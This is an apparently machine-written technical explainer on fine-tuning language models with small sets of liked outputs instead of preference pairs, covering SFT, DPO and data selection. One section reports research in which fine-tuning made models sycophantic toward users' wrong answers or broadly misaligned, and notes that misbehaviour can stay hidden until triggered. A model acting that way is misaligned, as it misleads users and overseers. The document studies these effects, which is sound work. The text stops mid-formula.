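# Small Unpaired Target Sets as Proxies for Preference Data in Language Model Fine-Tuning

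## Target sets, preference pairs and the two training losses

Developers adapt a trained language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Teaching a model which answers people prefer usually requires preference data, which pairs a better response with a worse one for each prompt. Many developers have only a few outputs they are happy with and no record of the ones they rejected. A small collection of wanted outputs is called a target set, and developers can use it as a partial substitute for preference data.

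Suppose a parcel company's support team wants a language model to draft replies to customers. The team has picked out 20 replies it likes, each with the customer message it answered, but nobody saved the drafts the team rejected. The company also has 100,000 general training examples, which are prompts of every sort with decent answers. Only a few of these resemble support work.

Each of the 20 is a target example, which is a prompt with one response that shows the desired behaviour. Together they form the target set. In practice, target sets range from a handful of examples to a few hundred. The set is unpaired because no example includes a worse response to the same prompt. A preference pair has one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The 100,000 general examples are the candidate pool, the existing data from which the team could select. In other projects,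 the pool consists of preference pairs that someone else collected.

Papers use several names for a target set. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) calls it a query set and defines it as a sample from the distribution of the target task. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) calls it a target validation set, *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He et al., 2026) calls it a target proxy, and *ZOIF* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) calls it a proxy set. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam et al., 2024) uses fewer than ten examples and calls them demonstrations. In a 2025 post on selective generalization, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used about 300 samples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as "proxy alignment data".

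A target set is a proxy in the sense that its examples stand in for a fuller statement of what the developer prefers. In data selection, "proxy" often refers instead to a proxy model, a small model that researchers run in place of a large one to save compute.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

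$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $T$ is the set of training examples and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so every token contributes a term of its own. The loss is zero when the model gives each target response a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

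A training step computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The model computes next-token probabilities from a score for each token. SFT raises the score of the token in the target response in proportion to how far its probability is from 1, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. SFT on a liked reply therefore lowers the scores of alternatives according to how likely they are, regardless of how bad they are. For example, it lowers the scores of a rude word and a good synonym by the same amount if the two were equally probable.

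### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which looks for a model whose responses earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without straying far from a reference model. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The best model for this objective has a known form:

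$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. The way round it is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Take that difference and $Z(x)$ cancels. The resulting loss contains nothing except language-model probabilities. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability of a response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model:

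$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "win") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for "lose"). The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio, $\log \rho$, measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model, and $\beta$ scales the difference between the two log-ratios. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to lower the loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists common values of $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1.

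Writing $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight on both. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference, so both values of $\hat r$ are zero and the weight is one half. The weight rises towards 1 for a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order and falls towards 0 once the model ranks the chosen response far above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the model degenerate.

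The support team has 20 values of $y_w$ and no $y_l$, so it can compute the SFT loss but not the DPO loss.

### Three possible replies

Finding a $y_l$ would not make the two losses equivalent. Suppose that a customer's message has only three possible replies: A, which the team likes, B, which it rejects, and C, which nobody has judged. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, work through such a case with a reference model that gives the three replies probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. SFT on A has a single lowest point, (1, 0, 0). DPO with A chosen and B rejected comes down to

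$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_\theta(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of B to A, so C does not affect it, and it approaches zero whenever B becomes negligible beside A. A model at (0.2, 0, 0.8) has fitted the pair perfectly, but it gives the liked reply less often than it did before training and answers four customers in five with a reply that nobody has looked at.

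With $\beta = 0.1$, the two losses compare as follows.

| Model | A (liked) | B (rejected) | C (unjudged) | SFT loss on A | DPO loss, A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Mostly A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Mostly C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.61 | 0.68 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C and some A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 |

"Mostly A" and "Mostly C" both make A twice as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, even though they would give a customer very different service.

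Xu, Fu and colleagues gave a starker example earlier, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Their reference model never produces C, yet the DPO loss still reaches zero when the trained model's probabilities are (0.1, 0, 0.9). The RLHF objective rules out that result because its penalty for leaving the reference is infinite if the model gives a reply that the reference never gives. DPO evaluates the reference model only on the two replies in the pair, so the penalty doesn't constrain the others. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem "likelihood underdetermination" and adds that once the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is wide enough, there is no remaining incentive to raise the chosen response's probability again.

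Which outcomes the loss allows is a separate question from which one training reaches. If A, B and C each had an independent score, DPO steps would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, and the model would move towards (1, 0, 0) after all. In a real language model the responses share parameters, so changing the score of one also changes the scores of similar responses. Yin and colleagues measured this effect by training small coding models on 2,500 examples and tracking the log-probability of several kinds of response every 100 updates. SFT steadily raised the log-probability of the chosen responses. DPO made every kind of response they tracked less likely, especially the rejected ones, and the chosen ones became less likely even when the model had been through SFT first. The lost probability moved to whatever output the model had already favoured. This fall in the chosen response's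 probability while the preference loss improves is called likelihood displacement, and it makes the three-reply example relevant to real training.

### What the rejected response adds

Despite this risk with DPO, one reason to use rejected replies is that they help separate what the team wants from what the liked replies merely have in common. Suppose all 20 liked replies name the cause of the delay and give a new delivery date, but are also short and open with an apology. Shortness may be an incidental feature, a property that the target examples share but that isn't part of what the team wants. SFT makes all of these properties more likely together. With DPO, if both replies in a pair are short and apologetic and only the chosen one gives a date, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and the date remains.

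*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on responses with a controlled number of bold section headings. SFT on chosen responses with two sections moved the model toward that number, cutting its average by 3.0 sections to 2.9. DPO on pairs whose chosen response had more sections than the rejected one extended that difference and raised the average, even though both responses had fewer sections than the model usually wrote.

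A liked reply is also only one point within the range of acceptable replies, and it doesn't show how far that range extends. A rejected reply that was nearly acceptable shows where the range ends. Patrick Winston argued for the value of such "near misses" in his 1970 work on concept learning, and *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found the same in language models. It reports that models learned far more from plausible but incorrect answers than from other negative examples, and that during one critical phase of training, an extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. Models trained on negative examples were also much better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

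The team never wants to see some replies, such as a promise of compensation that the company does not pay, but its 20 good replies rule these out only by omitting them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described preference learning as teaching "not just what to do but also what not to do", and asked when that improves on imitation. Their preference models judged responses much more accurately than imitation-trained models where quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but there was little difference where the answer was simply right or wrong. The coding experiments of Yin and colleagues, which measured what models write rather than how well they judge, fit this pattern. SFT beat DPO on correctness in all six models. Adding DPO after SFT raised the share of correct solutions that were efficient in five of the six,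 and efficiency is a matter of degree because a better solution may always exist. The quality of support replies is also mostly a matter of degree, so having no rejected replies is probably a real loss for the team.

How much it loses is less clear, but the best evidence is encouraging. Pan and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by quality, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. When they kept the rejected response at the worst tier and improved the chosen one from low to best, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the chosen response at the best tier and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. They also tried taking the rejected responses from the model itself as it trained (on-policy responses). In that case, for small $\beta$, the DPO gradient is approximately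 the SFT gradient plus a pull towards the reference model. The scores support this, with DPO reaching 37.6 and plain SFT reaching 35.8 on the same chosen responses.

The half of the data that the support team has looks like the more valuable half, at least for general conversation. This seems to conflict with the tenfold advantage of negative examples, probably because the tasks differ. Telling a true answer from a plausible false one depends on the boundary between them in a way that pleasant chat does not. Pan and colleagues also had over 40,000 UltraFeedback prompts with good chosen responses, so a team with 20 cannot assume that the two halves have the same relative value in its case.

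### Three uses of a target set

The simplest way to use the 20 replies is to train on them with the SFT loss. This needs no other data, and it teaches the model whatever the replies have in common, including incidental features.

The team could instead build pairs by keeping each liked reply as the chosen response and adding a rejected one, most easily by sampling it from the model. Askell and colleagues mentioned this option in a 2021 footnote, and Shaikh and colleagues developed it into a full method called DITTO. Sampling ten replies to each of the 20 customer messages would yield 200 pairs. No person would have compared the replies in these pairs, so the labels depend on the assumption that the model's reply is worse. A related method, *KTO* (2024), learns from separate responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, but it still needs some undesirable ones.

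Alternatively, the team can keep the 20 replies out of the training data and use them to choose other data. Nayak and colleagues formally define the goal as finding the subset of the candidate pool, of a given size, that gives a model trained on it the lowest average loss on the target set. Trying every subset is infeasible, so practical methods such as LESS estimate each candidate's influence, meaning how much training on it would change the loss on the target examples. The team uses the selected data for SFT if the pool holds ordinary examples, or for DPO if it holds preference pairs. The preference pairs provide rejections that somebody actually made, though on other people's prompts.

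Actual methods mix these uses. DITTO runs a short round of SFT on the demonstrations before it builds any pairs. Yang and colleagues also train briefly on the target set, but only to see which candidates in the pool become easier for the model as it adapts. The final model learns from the selected candidates. The uses differ in which data the final model trains on, and a description such as "we fine-tuned on the target set" may not specify this.

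Because a method can overfit to the examples that guide it, He et al. first split their validation data into a small proxy set, which guides selection, and a held-out set, which they use for neither selection nor training. A team with only 20 replies gives up a lot by doing this, because each reply it holds back for testing is one fewer to learn from.

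## How many target examples are needed

Whether 20 replies are enough depends on what the team wants to estimate with them. Some methods use a target set only to find the average direction in which training should move the model, which takes few examples to estimate. Covering the full range of customer messages takes more. Measuring how often the trained model succeeds can take even more. With 20 test replies, the standard error on a success rate of 80% is about nine percentage points.

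### The average direction

Many selection methods use the target set only through its average gradient. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, give the reason. Write $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss on an example $z$. A training step of size $\eta$ on a candidate $x$ lowers the average loss over $m$ target examples $z_1, \dots, z_m$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\Big\langle \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z_i),\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x) \Big\rangle$$

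The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The target examples affect it only through their mean gradient, so their usefulness depends on how close that mean is to the true gradient $g$, which the team would get by averaging over every message its customers might send.

Each target example has a gradient $g + e_i$, where $e_i$ is noise peculiar to that example. Suppose that the noise is $r$ times as long as $g$ and that different examples have independent noise. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always almost at right angles, so we can treat the noise vectors as perpendicular to $g$ and to one another. The squares of perpendicular lengths add up, so the sum of $m$ noise vectors has length $r|g|\sqrt{m}$ and their average has length $r|g|/\sqrt{m}$. The average gradient is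 then the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are $|g|$ and $r|g|/\sqrt{m}$. The cosine of its angle with the true gradient is

$$\cos \approx \frac{|g|}{\sqrt{|g|^2 + r^2|g|^2/m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/m}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. With $r = 3$, a single example gives a cosine of 0.32, 5 examples give 0.60, 20 give 0.83 and 100 give 0.96. Going from 5 to 20 examples improves the direction more than going from 20 to 100.

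The team won't know $r$ in advance but can estimate it from the target set. Under the same assumptions, the gradients of two individual examples have an average cosine of $1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.1 for $r = 3$. The team could compute the average cosine over all 190 pairs of its 20 replies. If it were 0.01, $r$ would be about 10. The average of the 20 gradients would then have a cosine of only 0.41 with the true direction, and the team would need about 420 replies to reach 0.9.

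The formula covers only noise that varies between examples. If all 20 replies come from the same snowy week, they share an error that more replies from that week would not remove.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) tests how quickly the selection of documents stabilizes as target examples are added. Its method finds the neurons that matter most when a small language model processes the target examples, then ranks web documents by how much they rely on the same neurons, averaged over the examples. The researchers drew target sets of 200 to 5,000 questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short story, with five random draws at each size. They ranked a million documents with each set and compared the results with the ranking from 10,000 questions. With 200 questions, the top fifth of the ranking overlapped by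 94% with the top fifth from 10,000 questions, and the top fifths from different draws of 200 overlapped by 92%.

This is good evidence that an average over similar items stabilizes with relatively few of them. The evidence is weaker for the support team, because HellaSwag questions all have the same form and the smallest set tested was ten times the size of the team's. Keeping a fifth of the pool is also a lenient cutoff, and a team that keeps only the top 1% would probably see its selection change more from one target set to another.

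### Rare cases

Suppose that a certain kind of message makes up a share $p$ of what customers send, and that the team draws its examples at random. Each draw misses that kind with probability $1-p$, so all $m$ draws miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^m$$

If one message in ten is a claim for a lost parcel, a set of 10 messages has a 35% chance of containing no such claim. The chance falls to 12% for a set of 20 and 0.5% for a set of 50. Rarer kinds of message need far more examples, as the last column of this table shows.

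| Target examples | Cosine with the true gradient ($r = 3$) | Chance of missing a 10% case | Chance of missing a 2% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.96 | under 0.01% | 13% |

The average stabilizes with far fewer examples than are needed to cover rare cases. A kind of message that makes up 2% of the total usually contributes only about 2% of the average, so leaving it out barely changes the direction. A well-estimated direction may therefore contain nothing about rare messages, such as those about parcels held at customs. For a 95% chance of including at least one example of a kind with share $p$, the team needs roughly $3/p$ random examples, which is 30 for a 10% share and 150 for a 2% share.

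The risk grows with the number of kinds of message. If messages fall into ten equally common kinds, a random set of 20 misses 1.2 of them on average and covers all ten only 21% of the time. A team that knows the kinds can avoid this by picking two replies for each, but it would still have to estimate what a good reply of each kind looks like from only two examples.

A small target set also causes problems for selection methods that try to cover it. In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026) selected about 1,350 training examples from a pool of 270,000. One scoring rule they tried, called facility location, scores each target example by its closest match among the candidates chosen so far. After about ten choices, every target example had a close match, so further candidates could add little to the score and the remaining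 choices were effectively random. The rule did worse than taking the candidates with the highest individual scores. A score that summed influence over all the target examples and penalised near-duplicates did not level off in this way.

### Experiments that vary the size of the set

Few researchers have trained models with target sets of different sizes and measured the results. *TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test. Its method builds a "fingerprint" for every token in the target examples by averaging the model's internal representations of that token, weighted by its importance in the model's attention pattern. It then scores each candidate by how well its tokens match the fingerprints.

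They used it to choose 5% of a general pool of 270,000 examples for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on that subset. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 27.37% with 5 target examples, 28.43% with 8, 29.52% with 10, 30.25% with 20, 29.84% with 50 and 30.18% with 100. Training on a random 5% of the pool gave 18.21%, and training on the whole pool gave 30.25%. Five target examples therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement over random selection that 20 gave, and using more than 20 gave no measurable further improvement.

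The selection method mattered more than the number of target examples. LESS, the gradient-based method of Xia and colleagues, reached 20.72% in the same setting, 8.8 points below TRIM with its usual 10 target examples. Going from 5 target examples to 100 changed TRIM's score by only 2.8 points.

The GSM8K result does not show that 20 examples are enough for every behaviour. GSM8K is a single task in which every problem has the same form and one correct number as its answer, so 20 problems represent it fairly well. The target examples were also used only to find useful material in the pool, not as training data, and much of their usefulness seems not to have depended on correct answers. When Nagaraj and colleagues gave each of 10 target problems the answer to a different problem, accuracy fell only from 29.52% to 27.29%, about the level reached with 5 correct examples. The method apparently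 responded mostly to the vocabulary and structure of worked mathematics. A support team, by contrast, needs to distinguish good replies from poor ones that may use the same words.

A second experiment in the same paper used a broader target. The pool was MathInstruct, which has 262,000 mathematics examples from 13 sources, and the target set contained 1, 4, 10 or 20 random examples from each source. The researchers selected half of the pool each time, trained Llama-2-7B on it and tested the model on six benchmarks. Only three of the benchmarks share a source with the pool, including MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

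| Target examples | GSM8K | MATH | Average, shared sources | Average, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random half) | 48.16 | 18.22 | 40.50 | 49.07 |
| 13 | 46.20 | 17.40 | 38.57 | 48.46 |
| 52 | 49.51 | 24.20 | 43.06 | 49.33 |
| 130 | 51.89 | 30.10 | 47.06 | 51.08 |
| 260 | 52.23 | 31.40 | 48.05 | 52.00 |

With 13 target examples, selection did worse than chance on five of the six benchmarks, probably because a single problem poorly represents a source that holds 20,000 problems on average. The set included every source, so a missing source can't explain the result. Accuracy was still rising slightly between 130 and 260 examples, well past the point where it had levelled off in the GSM8K test. A support inbox, with its refunds, address changes and complaints, is probably more like this mixture than like GSM8K.

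At the other extreme, a handful of examples can convey one person's writing style. Shaikh and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from one to seven, using emails and blog posts by ten authors, and had GPT-4 judge which of two texts sounded more like the author. The win rate of their method, DITTO, rose steeply over the first three demonstrations and more slowly after that. Small sets work well for style because it recurs in every sentence, so a single email contains dozens of observations of it, whereas a policy on refunds may come up only once in 20 emails.

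The DITTO experiments started from a model that already followed instructions. SFT on the base version of that model, which had only been pretrained, produced texts that won about 10% of comparisons with DITTO's. The researchers suspected that a few demonstrations could not teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

### LIMA and the figure of 1,000

The best-known figure is about 1,000 examples, from *LIMA* (2023), in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on that many carefully chosen prompts and responses. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of five other systems. The fine-tuned model beat a version of Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples, as well as DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The researchers took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis",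 which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use.

Later work supports the claim for format but not for ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples, from 100 to as many as 10,000. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, style and format mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling and accuracy grew as a power of the number of examples.

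They also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's evaluation prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. Fluent, chatty answers can win comparisons while being wrong, so a test based on general preference may make a small target set look sufficient when it isn't.

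Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis in terms of a task's complexity for a given model, which they define as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. For some tasks, programs of 151 kilobytes or less achieved strong performance. Reaching the best scores with models that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, far shorter programs reached the same scores.

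This helps to explain why seven demonstrations can be enough today when LIMA used 1,000. Most developers now start from a model that is already an assistant, and they only need to specify which of its possible behaviours they want. The team's 20 replies, at 100 words each, come to about 12 kilobytes of text, but they may not contain the right 12 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, for which they could use much larger training sets.

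### Sizes in use

The sizes that researchers use range from 4 to 10,000.

| Work | Purpose of the set | Target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | Chosen responses in preference pairs | 4 per person in a user study, 7 per author in a benchmark |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Selecting SFT data | 9 (TyDiQA), 10 (GSM8K), 81 (BBH), 285 (MMLU) |
| Yang and colleagues | Selecting SFT data | 81 (BBH), 285 (MMLU) |
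| Azarbal and colleagues | Proxy alignment data | About 300 |
| *LIMA* | Direct SFT | About 1,000 |
| Jain and colleagues | Selecting SFT data | 1,024 |
| *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* | Selecting pretraining data | 360 to 10,000, depending on the benchmark |

Several of these numbers are conventions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and evaluators usually show a model five worked examples per subject, for a total of 285. BBH has 27 reasoning tasks with three examples each, for a total of 81, and TyDiQA has one example for each of nine languages. Nagaraj and colleagues followed Xia and colleagues in basing the sizes of their target sets on these numbers. Their use of 81 examples for BBH is therefore not evidence that 81 are enough.

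The support team could split its 20 replies into two random halves and compare the average gradient of each. With $r = 3$, the halves should have a cosine of about 0.53, which corresponds to 0.83 between the full set and the true gradient. A cosine near zero between the halves would mean that the direction is still mostly noise and that almost any further good replies would help. If the halves agree well, the team would gain more by looking for good replies to the kinds of message missing from the set.

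## What makes a target set representative, and how to test it

A target set is representative only for a particular purpose. For example, twenty answers to customers with late parcels may represent a friendly tone well without representing the company's refund policy at all. Yang, Du and colleagues warn in *GradAlign* (2026) that a mismatched set leads to selecting the wrong problems for training, as when a team validates on general-knowledge questions but tests on competition mathematics.

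Write $p(x)$ for the distribution of prompts that the model will receive and $p(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of acceptable responses to a given prompt. A representative target set looks like a sample from the two together:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

For the support team, this means complaints, address changes and claims should appear in roughly the proportions customers send them. The replies should cover the range the team would accept, including long ones if those are fine. The replies also have to depend on the messages in the right way. For example, if the company pays claims made within 30 days and refuses later ones, the set has to contain both kinds of claim for anyone to infer the deadline from it.

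Incidental features, such as who wrote each reply, don't have to appear in any particular proportion, but they should be unrelated to what the replies do. If one person wrote every refusal, a model trained on the set can't separate refusing from that person's phrasing.

### Why matching the prompts is not enough

In *Task-Aware Data Selection via Proxy-Label Enhanced Distribution Matching for LLM Finetuning*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that select training data by matching instructions alone. Prompts with nearly the same wording can set different tasks. For example, the candidate pool might contain "My parcel says delivered but it isn't here" twice, once with a reply to the customer and once with the answer "negative", as a sentiment detection exercise. A method that compares only the messages would rate both as equally good matches for the support team's set.

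Cheng and colleagues instead match the joint distribution of instructions and task labels. Such labels rarely exist, so a language model infers "proxy labels" for the small target set, and the method extends them to the pool of candidate training examples. It then removes examples whose labels look wrong and picks a subset whose distribution fits the target. Models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples chosen this way from 300,000 did as well as or better than models trained on examples chosen by earlier methods.

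Labeling examples by task type would separate the sentiment exercise from the customer reply, but not a correct refusal from a mistaken refund, since both answer a claim. To tell those apart, the team has to check the actual responses. It can't rely on a selection method to reveal a problem, since the method of Nagaraj and colleagues worked almost as well with mismatched answers.

The support team's set has a gap of this kind. The team chose the replies partly because customers had responded with thanks, and customers seldom send thanks for a refusal. All 20 replies therefore grant the customer's request, so they fit the rule "grant requests that qualify" and the rule "grant every request" equally well.

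### Selective Generalization

A model can learn the broader rule from such data. In *Selective Generalization* (July 2025), Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on greatest-common-divisor (GCD) problems. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked whether it was right. The proposed answers were always correct, so every response confirmed them.

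The model improved at GCD problems and modular arithmetic, which the data did not include. It also became sycophantic, meaning it more often confirmed users' wrong answers to questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to capital cities and medical advice. The researchers tried to limit the sycophancy with a narrow proxy set in which the assistant corrected users' mistakes about capital cities.

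Their other setting used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. As a controlled test, they tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere. The proxy set was about 300 samples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A language model graded the models' answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers set the threshold for an aligned answer at 80 because the original model never scored below that.

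In both settings, the proxy set was less than a quarter the size of the training data and did not robustly cover the contexts where the unwanted behaviour appeared. The researchers compared seven methods, two of which involve LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

| Method | How it tries to preserve good behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | Adds the proxy examples to the SFT data, with extra weight in some runs | Medical: no benefit without extra weight, and a cost to the task with it |
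| KL penalty | Penalises changes in output probabilities on the proxy examples | Medical: one of the two best. GCD: promising |
| Representation constraint | Penalises changes in internal activations on the proxy examples | GCD: promising |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the proxy gradient | GCD: best balance |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers alongside the task | Medical: one of the two best |
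| Safe LoRA | Projects the weight changes onto the difference between a base model and its aligned version | Weak in both |
| O-LoRA | Learns the proxy data and the task in perpendicular sets of weight changes | Poor |

Mixed training, which most developers would try first, slightly reduced alignment on general questions in the medical setting. The model overfitted to the proxy, learning the particular answers but not the general behaviour they represented. Giving the proxy examples more weight improved general alignment, but the model then learned less of the task.

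Part of the problem was the quality of the proxy. Its answers came from a preference dataset, and the researchers noted that some were good only compared with the rejected answers. A chosen response is therefore not necessarily a target example on its own. A more varied set of safety examples worked better in mixed training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites other research to warn that even when mixing seems to work, it can leave misaligned behaviour hidden until a particular context triggers it.

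The KL penalty made better use of the same 300 samples. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty adds it to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{task}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{proxy}}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

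The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. SFT on a proxy example raises the probability of one response, while the KL term keeps the whole distribution close to the reference model's. In the earlier example with three possible replies, the SFT loss on reply A is zero when the model gives the replies probabilities of (1, 0, 0), but the KL divergence from the reference model is then 1.20. The divergence is zero only if the model still gives the three replies their original probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

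A KL penalty can therefore preserve a model's existing good behaviour, but it can't teach the model the support team's 20 replies. The team could apply the penalty on messages that the starting model already handles well while training the model on something else. Azarbal and colleagues also point to an independent experiment on the same medical data in which a KL penalty beat mixed training. DPO did about as well in their own medical setting, but it needs rejected answers, which an unpaired set lacks.

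Proxy examples about GCD reduced sycophancy on the GCD test questions, but examples from more distant subjects did not. The researchers concluded that a narrow proxy may protect mainly the categories close to it in meaning, though they called the evidence that distance predicts success anecdotal.

In a further test of this, Gemma had to name a colour when given a point on a plane and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. Once the model had learned the task perfectly, the researchers changed the correct colours for positive-emotion words and trained it on those words alone. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

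Adding 20 examples that used one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else. Adding examples with five words from one category raised accuracy across that category. It also raised accuracy in categories that the added data didn't include, which the researchers call spillover. Accuracy on random strings, the category least like positive emotions, began to recover after a single word. Even with more data, accuracy on negative emotions recovered slowly, and adding negative emotion words seldom improved accuracy in other categories.

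Negative-emotion words are close in meaning to the words whose colours had changed, which is probably why they were hard to protect. If the same is true of support messages, the team needs the most examples where two messages look alike but require different replies, such as a claim on day 29 and a claim on day 31.

The medical results are more reliable than the GCD results because repeated runs gave similar scores. In the GCD setting, the 95% intervals over six training runs were wide, even for training on the task data alone, so the ranking of methods could easily change. Both datasets also had a bias that a careful reader could spot in advance, and results may differ for subtler flaws.

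### How incidental features enter the gradient

Selection methods that use gradients have their own version of this problem. The previous section wrote the gradient of a target example as $g + e_i$, with $e_i$ as noise that averages away. If all the examples share an incidental feature, each gradient also contains a common part $c$. The average over many examples then tends towards $g + c$, and a candidate with gradient $h$ receives the score

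$$\langle g + c,\, h\rangle = \langle g, h\rangle + \langle c, h\rangle$$

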